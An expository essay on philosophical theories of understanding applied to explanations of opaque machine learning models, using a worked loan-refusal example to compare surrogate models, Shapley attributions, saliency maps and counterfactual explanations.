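# Philosophical accounts of understanding applied to explanations of opaque machine learning models

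## Opaque models, their explanations and the idea of understanding

Philosophical accounts of understanding are theories of what it takes to understand something, beyond having true information about it. Philosophers developed most of them with the natural sciences in mind, but more recently several authors have applied them to machine learning. Many of the most accurate machine learning models are too complex for anyone to follow, so researchers have built separate methods that explain a model after its training. A lender might use such a method to tell an applicant why it refused a loan, and a doctor might use one to check which symptoms led to a computer's diagnosis. The person who receives the explanation may or may not come to understand something as a result. If they do, they could understand the model, the single decision, or the *target phenomenon*, which is the part of the world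 the model makes predictions about (who repays loans, who has the flu).

### Why nobody can follow the model

Most of the discussion takes the deep neural network as its standard case. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes how one works. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by the weights of their connections, adds the results and sends a signal onward if the sum passes a threshold. The units are arranged in layers, and the last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" or "non-cat". Training changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake on an example. Developers know all of this, and each unit is easy to understand on its own. But a large network can have hundreds of billions of connections, and no programmer chose any of their weights.

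Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, writes that even a model's designers struggle to understand it because there are far too many calculations to follow and the calculations have no meaning that a person could readily identify. The lack of meaning is probably the bigger obstacle. A patient team could in principle verify all the arithmetic line by line without learning why the model classified a picture as a cat.

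Philosophers call this condition *epistemic opacity*, a term that comes largely from Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes his definition as a starting point. On this definition, a process is essentially opaque to a person at a given time if that person is by nature unable to know every element of the process relevant to knowing its result. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that simulations are opaque because they have more relevant steps than a human can follow. Humphreys added *representational opacity* for neural networks, which may sort their inputs by features that match no familiar human concept.

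Not every black box is opaque in this sense. Fleisher adopts a 2016 classification by Jenna Burrell, in which some models are closed because their owners keep the code secret, which publication would fix, and others are closed only to people without technical training, which teaching would ease. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, confines her analysis to the opacity that remains for experts who have the code. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register some 600 million particle collisions a second and the sorting procedure keeps about 100. Physicists there considered using deep learning algorithms for the sorting. These were faster than the old procedure, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept one collision and discarded another. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as structurally transparent,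 even though their inner workings elude understanding.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes *prediction opacity*, which concerns why a trained network gives its outputs, from *learning opacity*, which concerns how training made the network that way. Designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns.

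Philosophers disagree somewhat about how far opacity depends on the observer. Humphreys's definition refers to the observer's nature, whereas Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some instances of opacity do not arise from anyone's limitations. Claus Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. His definition has the advantage of allowing comparisons between methods, and it includes understanding. In what follows, an *opaque model* is a trained model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because of its size and because a training procedure, rather than a programmer, produced it.

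### A loan refusal and four ways to explain it

Explaining a program used to be easier. MYCIN, an early expert system that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, worked through explicit rules, and its question-answering component let physicians follow the reasoning behind its advice (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, 2024). An opaque model has no such rules to display. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of the model, or of one of its decisions, that a separate method produces after training. These methods differ considerably in what they need and what they deliver, and the differences are easiest to see in an example small enough to check by hand.

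Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, with all amounts in thousands. The lender approves applicants who score 20 or more, except that it always refuses those whose debt exceeds 15. An applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12 scores 38 − 24 = 14, so the lender refuses the application. This model is opaque to the applicant only because the applicant cannot see it. The reader can see it, and can therefore compare every explanation with how the model actually works.

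A *surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates an opaque model's outputs, either everywhere (a global surrogate) or only near one case (a local one). The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It needs one case and the ability to query the model, with no access to the inside. The method makes many altered copies of the case, collects the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the copies closest to the original the most weight. Formally it looks for

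$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the opaque model, *x* the case, and *G* the family of simple models on offer. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a candidate *g* imitates *f* near *x*, with $\pi_x$ setting what counts as near, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, for instance on the number of features that *g* uses.

LIME might generate copies of the refused applicant with incomes from 30 to 46 and debts from 9 to 15. The lender's score for each copy is exactly income minus twice the debt, so a linear surrogate fitted to the scores has the same formula and the same cut-off of 20. The applicant is given the weights +1 for income and −2 for debt. The explanation omits the lender's debt limit because none of the copies triggered it. This omission does no harm for the applicant's own case, but it would mislead somebody with an income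 of 60 and a debt of 16, who scores 28 and would pass under the surrogate but whom the lender refuses because of the debt limit.

A global surrogate would have to include the debt limit. A small decision tree could do this by first checking whether the debt exceeds 15 and using the score only if it does not, whereas any single linear rule will misclassify some applicants. The tree is easy to find for a model this small. For complex models, Ribeiro and colleagues consider finding explanations that hold for every input and that people can still read an unsolved challenge.

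*Feature attribution* delivers a list of numbers, one for each input feature, saying how much that feature contributed to one output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take theirs from cooperative game theory, where *Shapley values* divide a joint payout among players according to what each contributed. For a feature *i* out of a set *F* the value is

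$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!} \, \bigl[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \bigr]$$

Here *f*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* count as known. If the applicant's features are revealed one at a time, a feature's attribution is the change in output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. For the features not yet revealed, Lundberg and Lee use the expected output over the values those features might take. With a linear score and independent features, this is the same as setting each unrevealed feature to its average, and a feature's attribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

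A single baseline applicant can replace the average. If the baseline applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10, their score is 30. Lowering income to 38 reduces the score by 12, and raising debt to 12 reduces it by another 4, regardless of which change comes first. The attribution is therefore −12 for income and −4 for debt, which add up to −16, the change in score from 30 to 14.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: the numbers account for the output exactly, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution to the model grows never gets a smaller number. The theorem holds only for a given way of treating absent features, and the attributions can change with that choice. Another baseline applicant, with income 40 and debt 5, also scores 30, but against that baseline the same refusal yields −2 for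 income and −14 for debt. The attributions also depend on which output is explained. When the yes-or-no decision is attributed instead of the score, with the first baseline kept, income accounts for the entire change, because raising debt from the baseline's 10 to 12 does not change the decision at either income.

*Saliency maps* similarly show how strongly each pixel in an image influences the score for a given class, such as "dog". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Their method takes a single backward pass through the network, so it requires access to the network's internals. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes another method, covering parts of the image and observing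 how the classification changes. Both kinds of map need careful reading. Buijsman warns that people tend to see the highlighted patch in terms of their own concepts, for example as a shovel, when the network may be using its colour, its shape or some more complicated mixture.

The derivatives of the lending model's score are 1 for income and −2 for debt, so debt ranks first by size. Income ranked first in the attribution against the first baseline. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The derivative measures how the score would respond to a small change in the applicant's current income or debt, while the attribution divides the difference in score between the applicant and a baseline applicant among the features. A person who mistakes one ranking for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about what to do next.

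A *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, is more direct for that purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell 2017) gives the example of a person who failed to get a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The paper's general form lists some variables and their actual values, then gives other values for them and the result that would have followed with everything else constant. The refused applicant could be told either that the lender would have approved the loan with an income of 44 or that it would have done so with a debt of 9. Each change brings the score to exactly 20.

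There are many more counterfactuals, such as an income of 40 with a debt of 10. Wachter and colleagues say the explanation should ideally describe the smallest sufficient change. They leave open how to measure size, reasonably, since earning 6 more and owing 3 less are comparable only after someone has decided how much a thousand of income counts against a thousand of debt. They suggest that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, and that relevance depends on what the person can change. They also see it as an advantage that none of this requires examining the model's internal workings, partly because companies have an interest in keeping their algorithms secret.

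Judging the output of all four methods requires distinguishing faithfulness from reliability. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and *reliability* is how well the model's predictions match outcomes in the world. The local surrogate is perfectly faithful for every applicant with a debt of 15 or less, but comparing it with the lender's model can't establish whether that model is reliable, because that depends on who would have repaid. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They propose to estimate faithfulness on the altered copies and report the estimate to the user. The proposal is sensible but has an obvious gap, since in the lending case a surrogate that lacks the debt limit would get a perfect score.

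One of the main uses of a faithful explanation is to show that a model deserves no trust. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier was accurate on that collection of posts, but there was no reason to expect the same accuracy on any other.

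### Understanding as a philosophical topic

The inventors of these methods want them to produce understanding, but of different things. Ribeiro and colleagues aim at a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. Wachter and colleagues want to help a person understand why a particular decision was reached. Lundberg and Lee go further and hold that correctly interpreting a model's output supports understanding of the process the model represents. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objects that work on explanation has no well-defined goal without an account of what it is to understand a model or a decision.

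For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science had little to say about understanding. Some, such as Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem, doubted that science should aim to explain and judged theories by how well they describe. Mattioli and colleagues date the change to 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made explanation central to the philosophy of science with a strict model of it. On their model, an explanation is an argument in which the event to be explained follows logically from general laws and particular circumstances. Because an argument's validity doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, Hempel treated understanding as a psychological by-product. As Páez recounts, so did Wesley Salmon, who tied explanation to causes. On this view, once philosophers had the right theory of explanation, psychologists could deal with any remaining questions about understanding.

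The older view has some merit, because the feeling of having understood is a poor guide. People have it about things that are false, and Fleisher says it is generally agreed that understanding does not reduce to the "aha!" moment. But the older view overlooks the difference between knowing why something happens and understanding why, which matters a great deal to anyone who receives an explanation. Páez imagines a person who has often heard from serious sources that greenhouse gases are largely responsible for global warming, but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the earth is warming, but has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Páez concludes that the person does not understand why the earth is warming.

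The refused applicant could easily be in the same state. Suppose the lender tells them, truthfully, that it refused because their score was 14 and the minimum is 20. They can repeat this to a friend, and they would be right. They still could not say whether a pay rise of 5 would have been enough. (It would not: 43 − 24 = 19.)

Around 2000, epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, began to treat the difference between understanding and knowledge as a subject of its own. Jonathan Kvanvig in 2003 and Catherine Elgin in 2004 were among those who resisted the idea that understanding why something happens is just knowing its causes, an idea that Stephen Grimm defended in 2006. Some authors thought understanding was a more valuable achievement than knowledge. Some thought it was immune to *Gettier cases*, in which a belief is well supported but true only by luck, so most philosophers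 don't count it as knowledge. Páez lists these reasons for separating the two, and adds that each has been controversial.

Philosophers of science came to the topic by studying what scientists do with models and simulations. They found that scientists often reach understanding without a traditional explanation, and that even when they have one, they often do not yet understand. In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks connected understanding with the ability to think about how things would have gone under different conditions. Kareem Khalifa argued in 2012 that no new subject was necessary, because a good theory of what it is to know a scientific explanation already captures everything of philosophical interest in scientific understanding. Philosophers still agree on some points, including that understanding comes in degrees. For example, a layperson who has heard the growing frequency of wildfires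 explained in terms of drought and average temperature understands it to some degree, but less well than a climate scientist does.

Philosophers who discuss explanations of opaque models often use the terms *grasping* and *what-if question*. *Grasping* means seeing how things depend on one another, which understanding requires in addition to knowing true statements. The word is a metaphor, and most authors spell it out as a set of abilities, such as following an explanation, giving one, and using the information in it. A *what-if question* asks what would have happened had something been different, and answering such questions correctly is a common test of grasping.

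*Factivity* is the requirement that the explanation through which a person understands something be true. If the lender had blamed the applicant's postcode, which the model does not use, then on a factive view the applicant would not understand the refusal, however satisfied they felt. Philosophers dispute how strictly the requirement holds. An *idealization* is a falsehood deliberately included in a model because it serves the model's purpose, as when a physicist leaves out friction to show the effect of gravity more clearly. The local surrogate's missing debt limit has a similar effect, since it simplifies the rule without making it less accurate for cases close to the applicant's. But the limit is missing because of where the altered copies happened to fall, not because anyone decided to leave it out.

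## Understanding the model, the decision or the phenomenon

A surrogate that omits the lender's debt limit can explain well why the lender refused one applicant but still be a bad account of the lender's model. Anyone judging an explanation therefore first has to settle what its recipient wants to understand.

### Three questions about one refusal

The refused applicant could ask about the model (how does it score people?), about the decision (why did it refuse me?) or about the target phenomenon (do people with my income and debt fail to repay, and if so, why?). Answering one often leaves the others unanswered.

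The lender's full rule explains how the model scores people and, together with the applicant's figures, why the lender refused them. But it contains no information about repayment. The lender could use the same rule in two towns, one where half of the people who score 14 would default on a loan and another where only one in fifty would. An applicant could understand the model perfectly and still be unable to tell which kind of town they live in. The lender might not know either, because it has no repayment records for people it refused.

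Knowing why people default on loans doesn't explain the refusal. An economist may know that heavily indebted people often default because one unexpected bill leaves them unable to pay the next instalment. This could be true of everyone in the applicant's town even if the lender's model based its decisions on postcode rather than debt.

An explanation of one decision reveals little about the model. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12 because of the score, and one with an income of 60 and a debt of 16 because of the debt limit. Someone who understood only one of these refusals could not reconstruct the rule. The lending rule is enough to explain every decision, but general knowledge of a deep neural network is not enough to explain its decisions. Páez points out that a person can have a true explanation of a network's design and purpose and still be unable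 to explain any specific decision.

A model can also be completely transparent without giving anyone much understanding of its target phenomenon. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated, by a process simple enough for a child to learn. The model shows that individual preferences alone could produce segregation, but only evidence about actual residents can show whether they did, and Sullivan notes that limited evidence of this kind came many years later. She also argues that people can gain understanding of a phenomenon from a model they do not understand. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with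 deep learning?*, tries to resolve the resulting controversy.

Computer scientists do not always distinguish these objects of understanding. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, compare two definitions of *interpretability*, the usual term in computer science for how well people can understand a model. Gilpin and colleagues require that people can understand a system's operations, while Murdoch and colleagues require that people can extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data or learned by the model. A lender's analyst could satisfy the second definition by discovering that customers with large debts default more often, without knowing how the model computes a score.

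### Understanding a system and understanding why

Epistemologists have a pair of terms that roughly matches the difference between understanding a model and understanding a decision. *Objectual understanding* is understanding a whole system or subject. Linda Zagzebski describes it as grasping how parts relate to other parts, and perhaps to the whole. Stephen Grimm describes its target as a system or structure whose parts depend on one another in various ways. John Greco calls it knowledge of a system of dependence relations, whereas Zagzebski's wording leaves open whether it is a kind of knowledge. In the lending model, the parts are income, debt, the score, the cut-off and the debt limit. A clerk who has memorised the rule may never have noticed that income stops mattering once the debt exceeds 15. Someone who has noticed this understands the model better, even if both can recite the rule.

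*Understanding-why* is understanding why something in particular is the case, such as why a lender refused a particular application. It requires explanatory information, whereas objectual understanding, according to Beisbart and Räz, may not need an explanation. For example, sorting animals into species might improve a biologist's understanding of them without explaining anything.

Páez argues that objectual understanding and understanding-why are not really separate, although it seems natural to pair the first with models and the second with decisions. He gives the example of a person who knows that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but does not understand why. Repeating the cause would not help this person, who lacks a basic understanding of the structure, chemistry and behaviour of the atmosphere and so can neither answer what-if questions nor estimate how likely various future scenarios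 are. Understanding why the earth is warming therefore depends on objectual understanding of the larger subject. Páez follows Grimm in concluding that understanding-why is itself objectual understanding at a local level. For machine learning, this means that nobody can understand a model's decision without understanding the model to some degree.

The lending example partly supports the argument. Suppose three people, each with an income of 38 and a debt of 12, are refused loans and given different explanations. The table shows what each person could work out about three changed applications.

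| Changed application | Knows only that an income of 44 would have been enough | Has the local surrogate | Has the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44, debt 12 | loan | loan | loan |
| Income 44, debt 13 | cannot tell | no loan | no loan |
| Income 52, debt 16 | cannot tell | loan (wrong) | no loan |

The more people know about the model, the more what-if questions they can answer. The person with the surrogate makes a mistake because the surrogate is faithful only for debts up to 15. If they had also known this limit, they would have known not to rely on the surrogate for a debt of 16. Páez therefore wants simplified models to be as faithful as possible and to come with a full statement of their limitations.

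One objection is that an applicant could learn to answer what-if questions by trial and error. If the lender let people test figures on a website, the applicant would find that they need an income of 44 with a debt of 12, 42 with a debt of 11, and 40 with a debt of 10, and would soon see that every extra thousand of debt requires another two thousand of income. Páez anticipates this and replies that trial and error yields only generalizations with a very weak inductive base, whereas true counterfactual reasoning is theoretical and uses knowledge of how the model works. The applicant's generalization is indeed fragile, because it fails as soon as the debt exceeds 15, and the applicant could not tell this from the trials. The problem is much worse for image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues describe how changes that people can barely see may put an image in a different class, so trying a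 few variations of a picture gives someone little basis for predicting how the next one will be classified.

But the reply proves less than Páez needs. Within the range that the applicant has tested, their answers are correct because the applicant has found out how the decision depends on income and debt. Elsewhere in the same paper, Páez says that one way to begin to understand a system is to adjust a lever or an input variable and observe the effects on other parts of the system. He could say that the applicant understands less of the system because they see the effects only on the final decision, but that would be a difference of degree.

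Páez's premise that understanding-why depends on a larger body of knowledge also holds better for global warming than for simpler cases. A person who knows almost nothing about electricity can understand that the kitchen light went out because somebody flipped the switch. They know that the light would have stayed on if nobody had touched the switch, and that it will come back on if somebody flips it again. They need to know so little about wiring that this knowledge hardly seems to count as objectual understanding of a system. Páez's conclusion is probably most defensible as the modest claim that people understand a decision better the more they grasp how the model behaves in similar cases. In a separate dispute, he disagrees with most epistemologists about whether understanding also requires entirely true information.

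### What a counterfactual gives the applicant

Wachter and colleagues start from the person whom a decision affects. They think an explanation should help this person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time, all without explaining the model's internal logic. Lenders already have to explain some decisions. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, cite laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States, and note that a bank that denies a loan must be able to give a clear and understandable reason. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends a priority similar to that of Wachter and colleagues, but more generally. Because a deep network's computations are so hard to follow, he thinks researchers are broadly right to put explanations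 that people can follow ahead of complete and faithful ones.

Some epistemologists hold that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that *q* explains why someone believes *p* if they would not believe *p* were *q* false. In their example, somebody considers a person more trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even though it has no bearing on whether the person deserves trust. In a counterfactual explanation, the model's output takes the place of the belief. It can be true that the lender would have approved the loan with an income of 44, whether or not income has anything to do with repayment. The explanation covers only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, not the inside of the model or the target phenomenon.

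Counterfactuals are most useful for getting a better result next time. An applicant who learns that a debt of 9 would be low enough can start paying off the other 3. This advice can fail if the lender changes its model in the meantime, or if the counterfactual depends on something the applicant cannot change, such as their age.

For contesting a decision, the results are more mixed. If the lender recorded an income of 38 and the applicant actually earns 44, the counterfactual shows that the error mattered. It can also expose discrimination, as Wachter and colleagues demonstrate with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They asked what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be exactly average, and searched for the answer by solving

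$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *f* is the network, *x* the actual student, *x′* the changed student and *y′* the desired prediction. The squared term pulls the prediction towards *y′*, with λ increasing until the prediction is close enough. The distance *d* keeps the changed student similar to the actual one.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. For a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, a search using ordinary squared distance raised the grade average to 5.3 and hardly changed the exam score. When the researchers adjusted the distance for how widely each feature varies among students, the search gave a much more realistic grade average of 3.4, with an exam score of 33.4. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white. For a white student with a grade average of 2.7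 and an exam score of 18.3, the counterfactual raised both figures and left race unchanged.

The Black student therefore has evidence that the network's prediction depends on race, but the white student does not, although the same network made both predictions. Wachter and colleagues accept the general point that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged cannot show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to detect systematic bias better than any explanation of individual decisions. So a person can have a correct explanation of their own case without learning what is most objectionable about the model.

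Beisbart and Räz point to another limit. A person with a legal right to an explanation arguably wants to know the reasons that justify the decision. The applicant who learns that an income of 44 would have been enough still does not know whether 20 is a sensible minimum score, which depends partly on who repays. So a complaint about one decision can lead to a question about the target phenomenon. They add that giving the justifying reasons will require explaining the decision to some extent, but not fully explaining how the system works.

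Whether a counterfactual helps someone understand why they were refused depends on what they can do with it. An applicant who has only one is in much the same position as the person who knows that greenhouse gases cause warming. They have a true answer to a single what-if question, which is better described as "usable information" than as "understanding". But suppose they receive several counterfactuals, for debts of 10, 11 and 12, and notice the same pattern as the person testing figures on the website. They could then work out, without being told, that with a debt of 9 their present income of 38 would be enough. This is a modest, local kind of understanding-why. The applicant has reached it without seeing inside the model, as Wachter and colleagues promise, but only by grasping part of how the model behaves, as Páez's argument requires.

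### Why deep learning works at all

Someone could thoroughly understand a trained network and each of its decisions, yet not know why training produced a network that works. A research project at the University of Bern distinguishes these two gaps in people's understanding of deep learning. One is a lack of interpretability, in that people do not understand how the models accomplish their tasks. The other is the lack of a theory of deep learning, since many of the models' mathematical properties are unknown.

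Much of the puzzle concerns *generalization*, which is success on cases that were not in the training data. Statistical theory had suggested that a model with more adjustable parameters than training examples could memorize the examples and would then do badly on new ones. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that networks with millions of parameters can learn their training examples perfectly even when the labels are random, which requires memorizing them. Yet networks of the same design do well on new cases after training on correct labels, so something other than a limited capacity to memorize must explain why they generalize. Later experiments showed that as networks grow, their error on new cases can fall, then rise around the size at which they first fit the training data perfectly, and then fall again. Freeborn (2026) reviews these findings in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning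 Systems* while addressing a different question, whether machines themselves understand anything, and argues that they often do, though in a fragmented way.

Beisbart and Räz discuss Tishby and Zaslavsky's proposed explanation of why deep learning succeeds. On this proposal, a network balances predicting accurately against compressing its input, keeping what helps with the prediction and discarding much of the rest. Räz has connected the proposal with Wesley Salmon's theory of statistical explanation, on which an explanation consists of the factors that make a difference to an event's probability. If the connection holds, people could understand deep learning's success through a kind of explanation that philosophers already know from other sciences.

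A good theory of generalization would not answer the applicant's questions. Suppose the lender replaced its rule with a neural network, and somebody proved that networks trained this way rarely do much worse on new applicants than on past ones, provided the new applicants resemble the past ones. The lender would have a better reason to rely on the network. But a similar proof might cover a network that diagnoses skin cancer, and the proof about the lender's network would not explain why the lender refused the applicant or why people default.

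Beisbart and Räz suggest treating interpretability as objectual understanding because people ask several kinds of questions about a model, and requests for an explanation are only one kind. They think people may reasonably differ over which questions matter, but that whether someone has properly answered a given question is an objective fact. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies kinds of interpretability by both the part of machine learning that people want to explain and the part they use to explain it. He also argues that contrasts between models and between data are worth considering, as well as contrasts between inputs. The applicant's counterfactuals about income and debt all compare their application with a different application to the same model, so these counterfactuals can't answer questions that compare models or training data. For example,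 the applicant might want to know why this model refused them when the lender's previous model would have approved the loan, or whether they would still have been refused if the lender had trained this model on loans from another region.

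## Grasping dependencies and answering what-if questions

An applicant who knows only their score and the minimum cannot say whether a pay rise would change the outcome, because they have not grasped how the decision depends on income and debt. Some philosophers describe grasping as a set of abilities, though they disagree about which abilities matter. Others think that knowledge is enough for understanding.

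### Grasping as an ability

What-if questions are prominent largely because of James Woodward's 2003 theory of causal explanation, on which an explanation shows what an outcome depends on and therefore how it would differ under other conditions. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski apply a similar idea to the person who has the explanation. Páez draws on their inferential account for machine learning in *Axe the X in XAI*, which followed his paper on the pragmatic turn. On this account, people understand something if they can say what would have happened had things been different, what would happen if somebody changed certain things, and how to bring about a change they want. The refused applicant would have to know that a debt of 10 would still have been too much (38 − 20 = 18), that they will qualify next year if their income falls to 36 and their debt to 7 (36 − 14 = 22), and that without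 a pay rise they need to bring their debt down to 9.

Alison Hills lists several abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Speith, Crook and colleagues mention following an explanation, explaining in one's own words and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases. Someone who can only repeat that 14 is less than 20 can perhaps follow an explanation. To draw conclusions about similar cases, they would have to be able to say whether the lender would also refuse their sister, who has an income of 40 and a debt of 11. It would, because her score is 18, but nobody could work this out from the applicant's score and the minimum.

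On Daniel Wilkenfeld's 2013 account, someone who understands has a mental representation that they can manipulate, for instance by changing the debt in their picture of the rule and seeing what follows. Ylikoski takes almost the opposite view. He thinks people evaluate somebody's understanding by looking at performance, and judge the person's internal model by that performance, not the other way round.

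The two accounts disagree about some unusual cases. A person who can no longer speak or move may still have the mental representation but fail every test of what they can do. Another person may give the right answers by parroting them or by luck. The disagreement matters less for evaluating explanation methods, because nobody can inspect an applicant's mental representation, so even someone who agrees with Wilkenfeld has to ask questions. But it does affect how to interpret a failure. If Wilkenfeld is right, an applicant who gets the arithmetic wrong under time pressure may still have understood the rule.

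Smith (2014) combines the two ideas in *Explanation, understanding, and control*. On this account, to understand why something is so, a person must represent a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. An applicant who knows only that an income of 44 would have been enough can only plan to earn 6 more, and has no alternative if their employer has frozen pay. An applicant who knows the formula could instead plan to earn 2 more and pay off 2 of the debt.

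### The reply that grasping is knowledge

Khalifa's reductionist view is that understanding why something happens is just knowing explanations of it. Students who have memorized a correct explanation without understanding it are an apparent counterexample. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa replies that understanding comes in degrees, so these students do understand a little, and that they lack further knowledge, such as causal or theoretical details or better explanations. The refused applicant fits this description well. They don't know that the score is income minus twice the debt, and once they learn it, they can answer the question about the pay rise by subtraction. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, likewise holds that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it, although he still uses "grasping" to name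 a mental act.

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, shows what a formal version of such a view can look like. Write *t* : φ for "*t* explains φ" and *K* for "the person knows that". Knowing why φ is the case then has the form

$$\exists t \; K(t : \varphi)$$

and understanding why has the form

$$\exists t_1 \exists t_2 \; K\bigl(t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi)\bigr)$$

The second formula requires the person to know an explanation of why the first explanation explains. If φ is the refusal, $t_1$ could be the applicant's score of 14, and $t_2$ the lender's way of calculating scores and its minimum of 20. Wei replaces this single step with a series of levels. The lowest is knowing why, the second is everyday understanding, and ideal understanding means reaching every finite level. The logic doesn't specify what makes one level more demanding than another, but Wei's candidates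 include how well an explanation holds up under counterfactual changes. So anyone who applies the logic may still need what-if questions to judge which explanations are better.

A harder case for the reductionist is a person who knows the lender's whole rule, and knows that it explains the refusal, but cannot apply it to next year's figures. This person seems to need practice more than further facts. Khalifa partly avoids the problem by assuming that people who know an explanation can deduce its consequences. That is reasonable, but it assumes an ability, and philosophers can still dispute whether the ability is part of understanding or only necessary for it. Either way, the practical test is to ask the person questions whose answers they haven't heard.

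### Two ability-based standards for explainable AI

In 2018, eleven research groups with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, were developing explainable AI in different ways, and there was no agreed standard for comparing their explanations. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, proposed one. An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can understand "x because y", and Kim measures this understanding with three conditions:

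- The audience can answer what-if questions relevant to the context (the counterfactual condition).
- The content of the explanation is reasonably accurate (the moderate factivity condition).
- The audience does not get the answers right by luck (the no-luck condition).

Without the second condition, an explanation that hypnotized doctors into trusting a diagnosis might count as a good one. Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each field. The minimum would be a convention, like the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

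Kim's two worked examples show how much the choice of what-if question matters. In one, a bank's AI has rejected a Black applicant's mortgage application, so the bank submits ten fake applications with equal qualifications. The AI accepts all five from white applicants and two of the five from Black applicants. The bank then finds that the AI had learned to associate African American names with postcodes where many people are poor, and poverty with poor repayment, and it explains this to the applicant. Kim tests the applicant's understanding by asking whether approval would have been more likely if their name had sounded white. The applicant should answer yes. But anyone who had seen only the results of the ten applications would also answer yes, so a correct answer is no evidence that the explanation helped. A better question would be whether the same applicant would have done better with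 an address in a richer area. The answer isn't clear from the bank's explanation, and Kim's question would not reveal that weakness.

In the other example, a system classifies a picture as a cardinal rather than a scarlet tanager because the bird has no black wings. Kim asks what would happen if the bird did have black wings, and counts "less likely to be a cardinal" as the correct answer. But another option, "more likely to be a scarlet tanager", follows from the explanation just as well, so a person who had grasped the explanation could choose it and be marked wrong.

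To rule out luck, Kim proposes asking several variations of a question and checking that the answers are consistent. Someone guessing between two options has a 1 in 2 chance of getting one question right, but only a 1 in 32 chance of getting five independent questions right.

Speith and colleagues ask for more than a single score. They set four criteria for a useful concept of understanding in explainable AI. It should draw on research from all the disciplines involved, be versatile enough for different people and situations, be measurable in experiments, and clarify how understanding contributes to things society wants from AI, such as fairness. They argue that abilities meet all four, and they sort the relevant ones into six clusters, which they illustrate with a system that ranks job applicants:

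| Cluster | What a person with the ability can do |
|---|---|
| Recognizing | Read the output as placing an applicant called April tenth |
| Assessing | Judge when an output is inadequate or unreasonable |
| Predicting | Anticipate how the system will rank an applicant |
| Intervening | Find and make a change that achieves a chosen result |
| Explaining | Describe what caused a ranking, or how the parts of the system produce it |
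| Designing | Specify the parts of such a system and how they work together |

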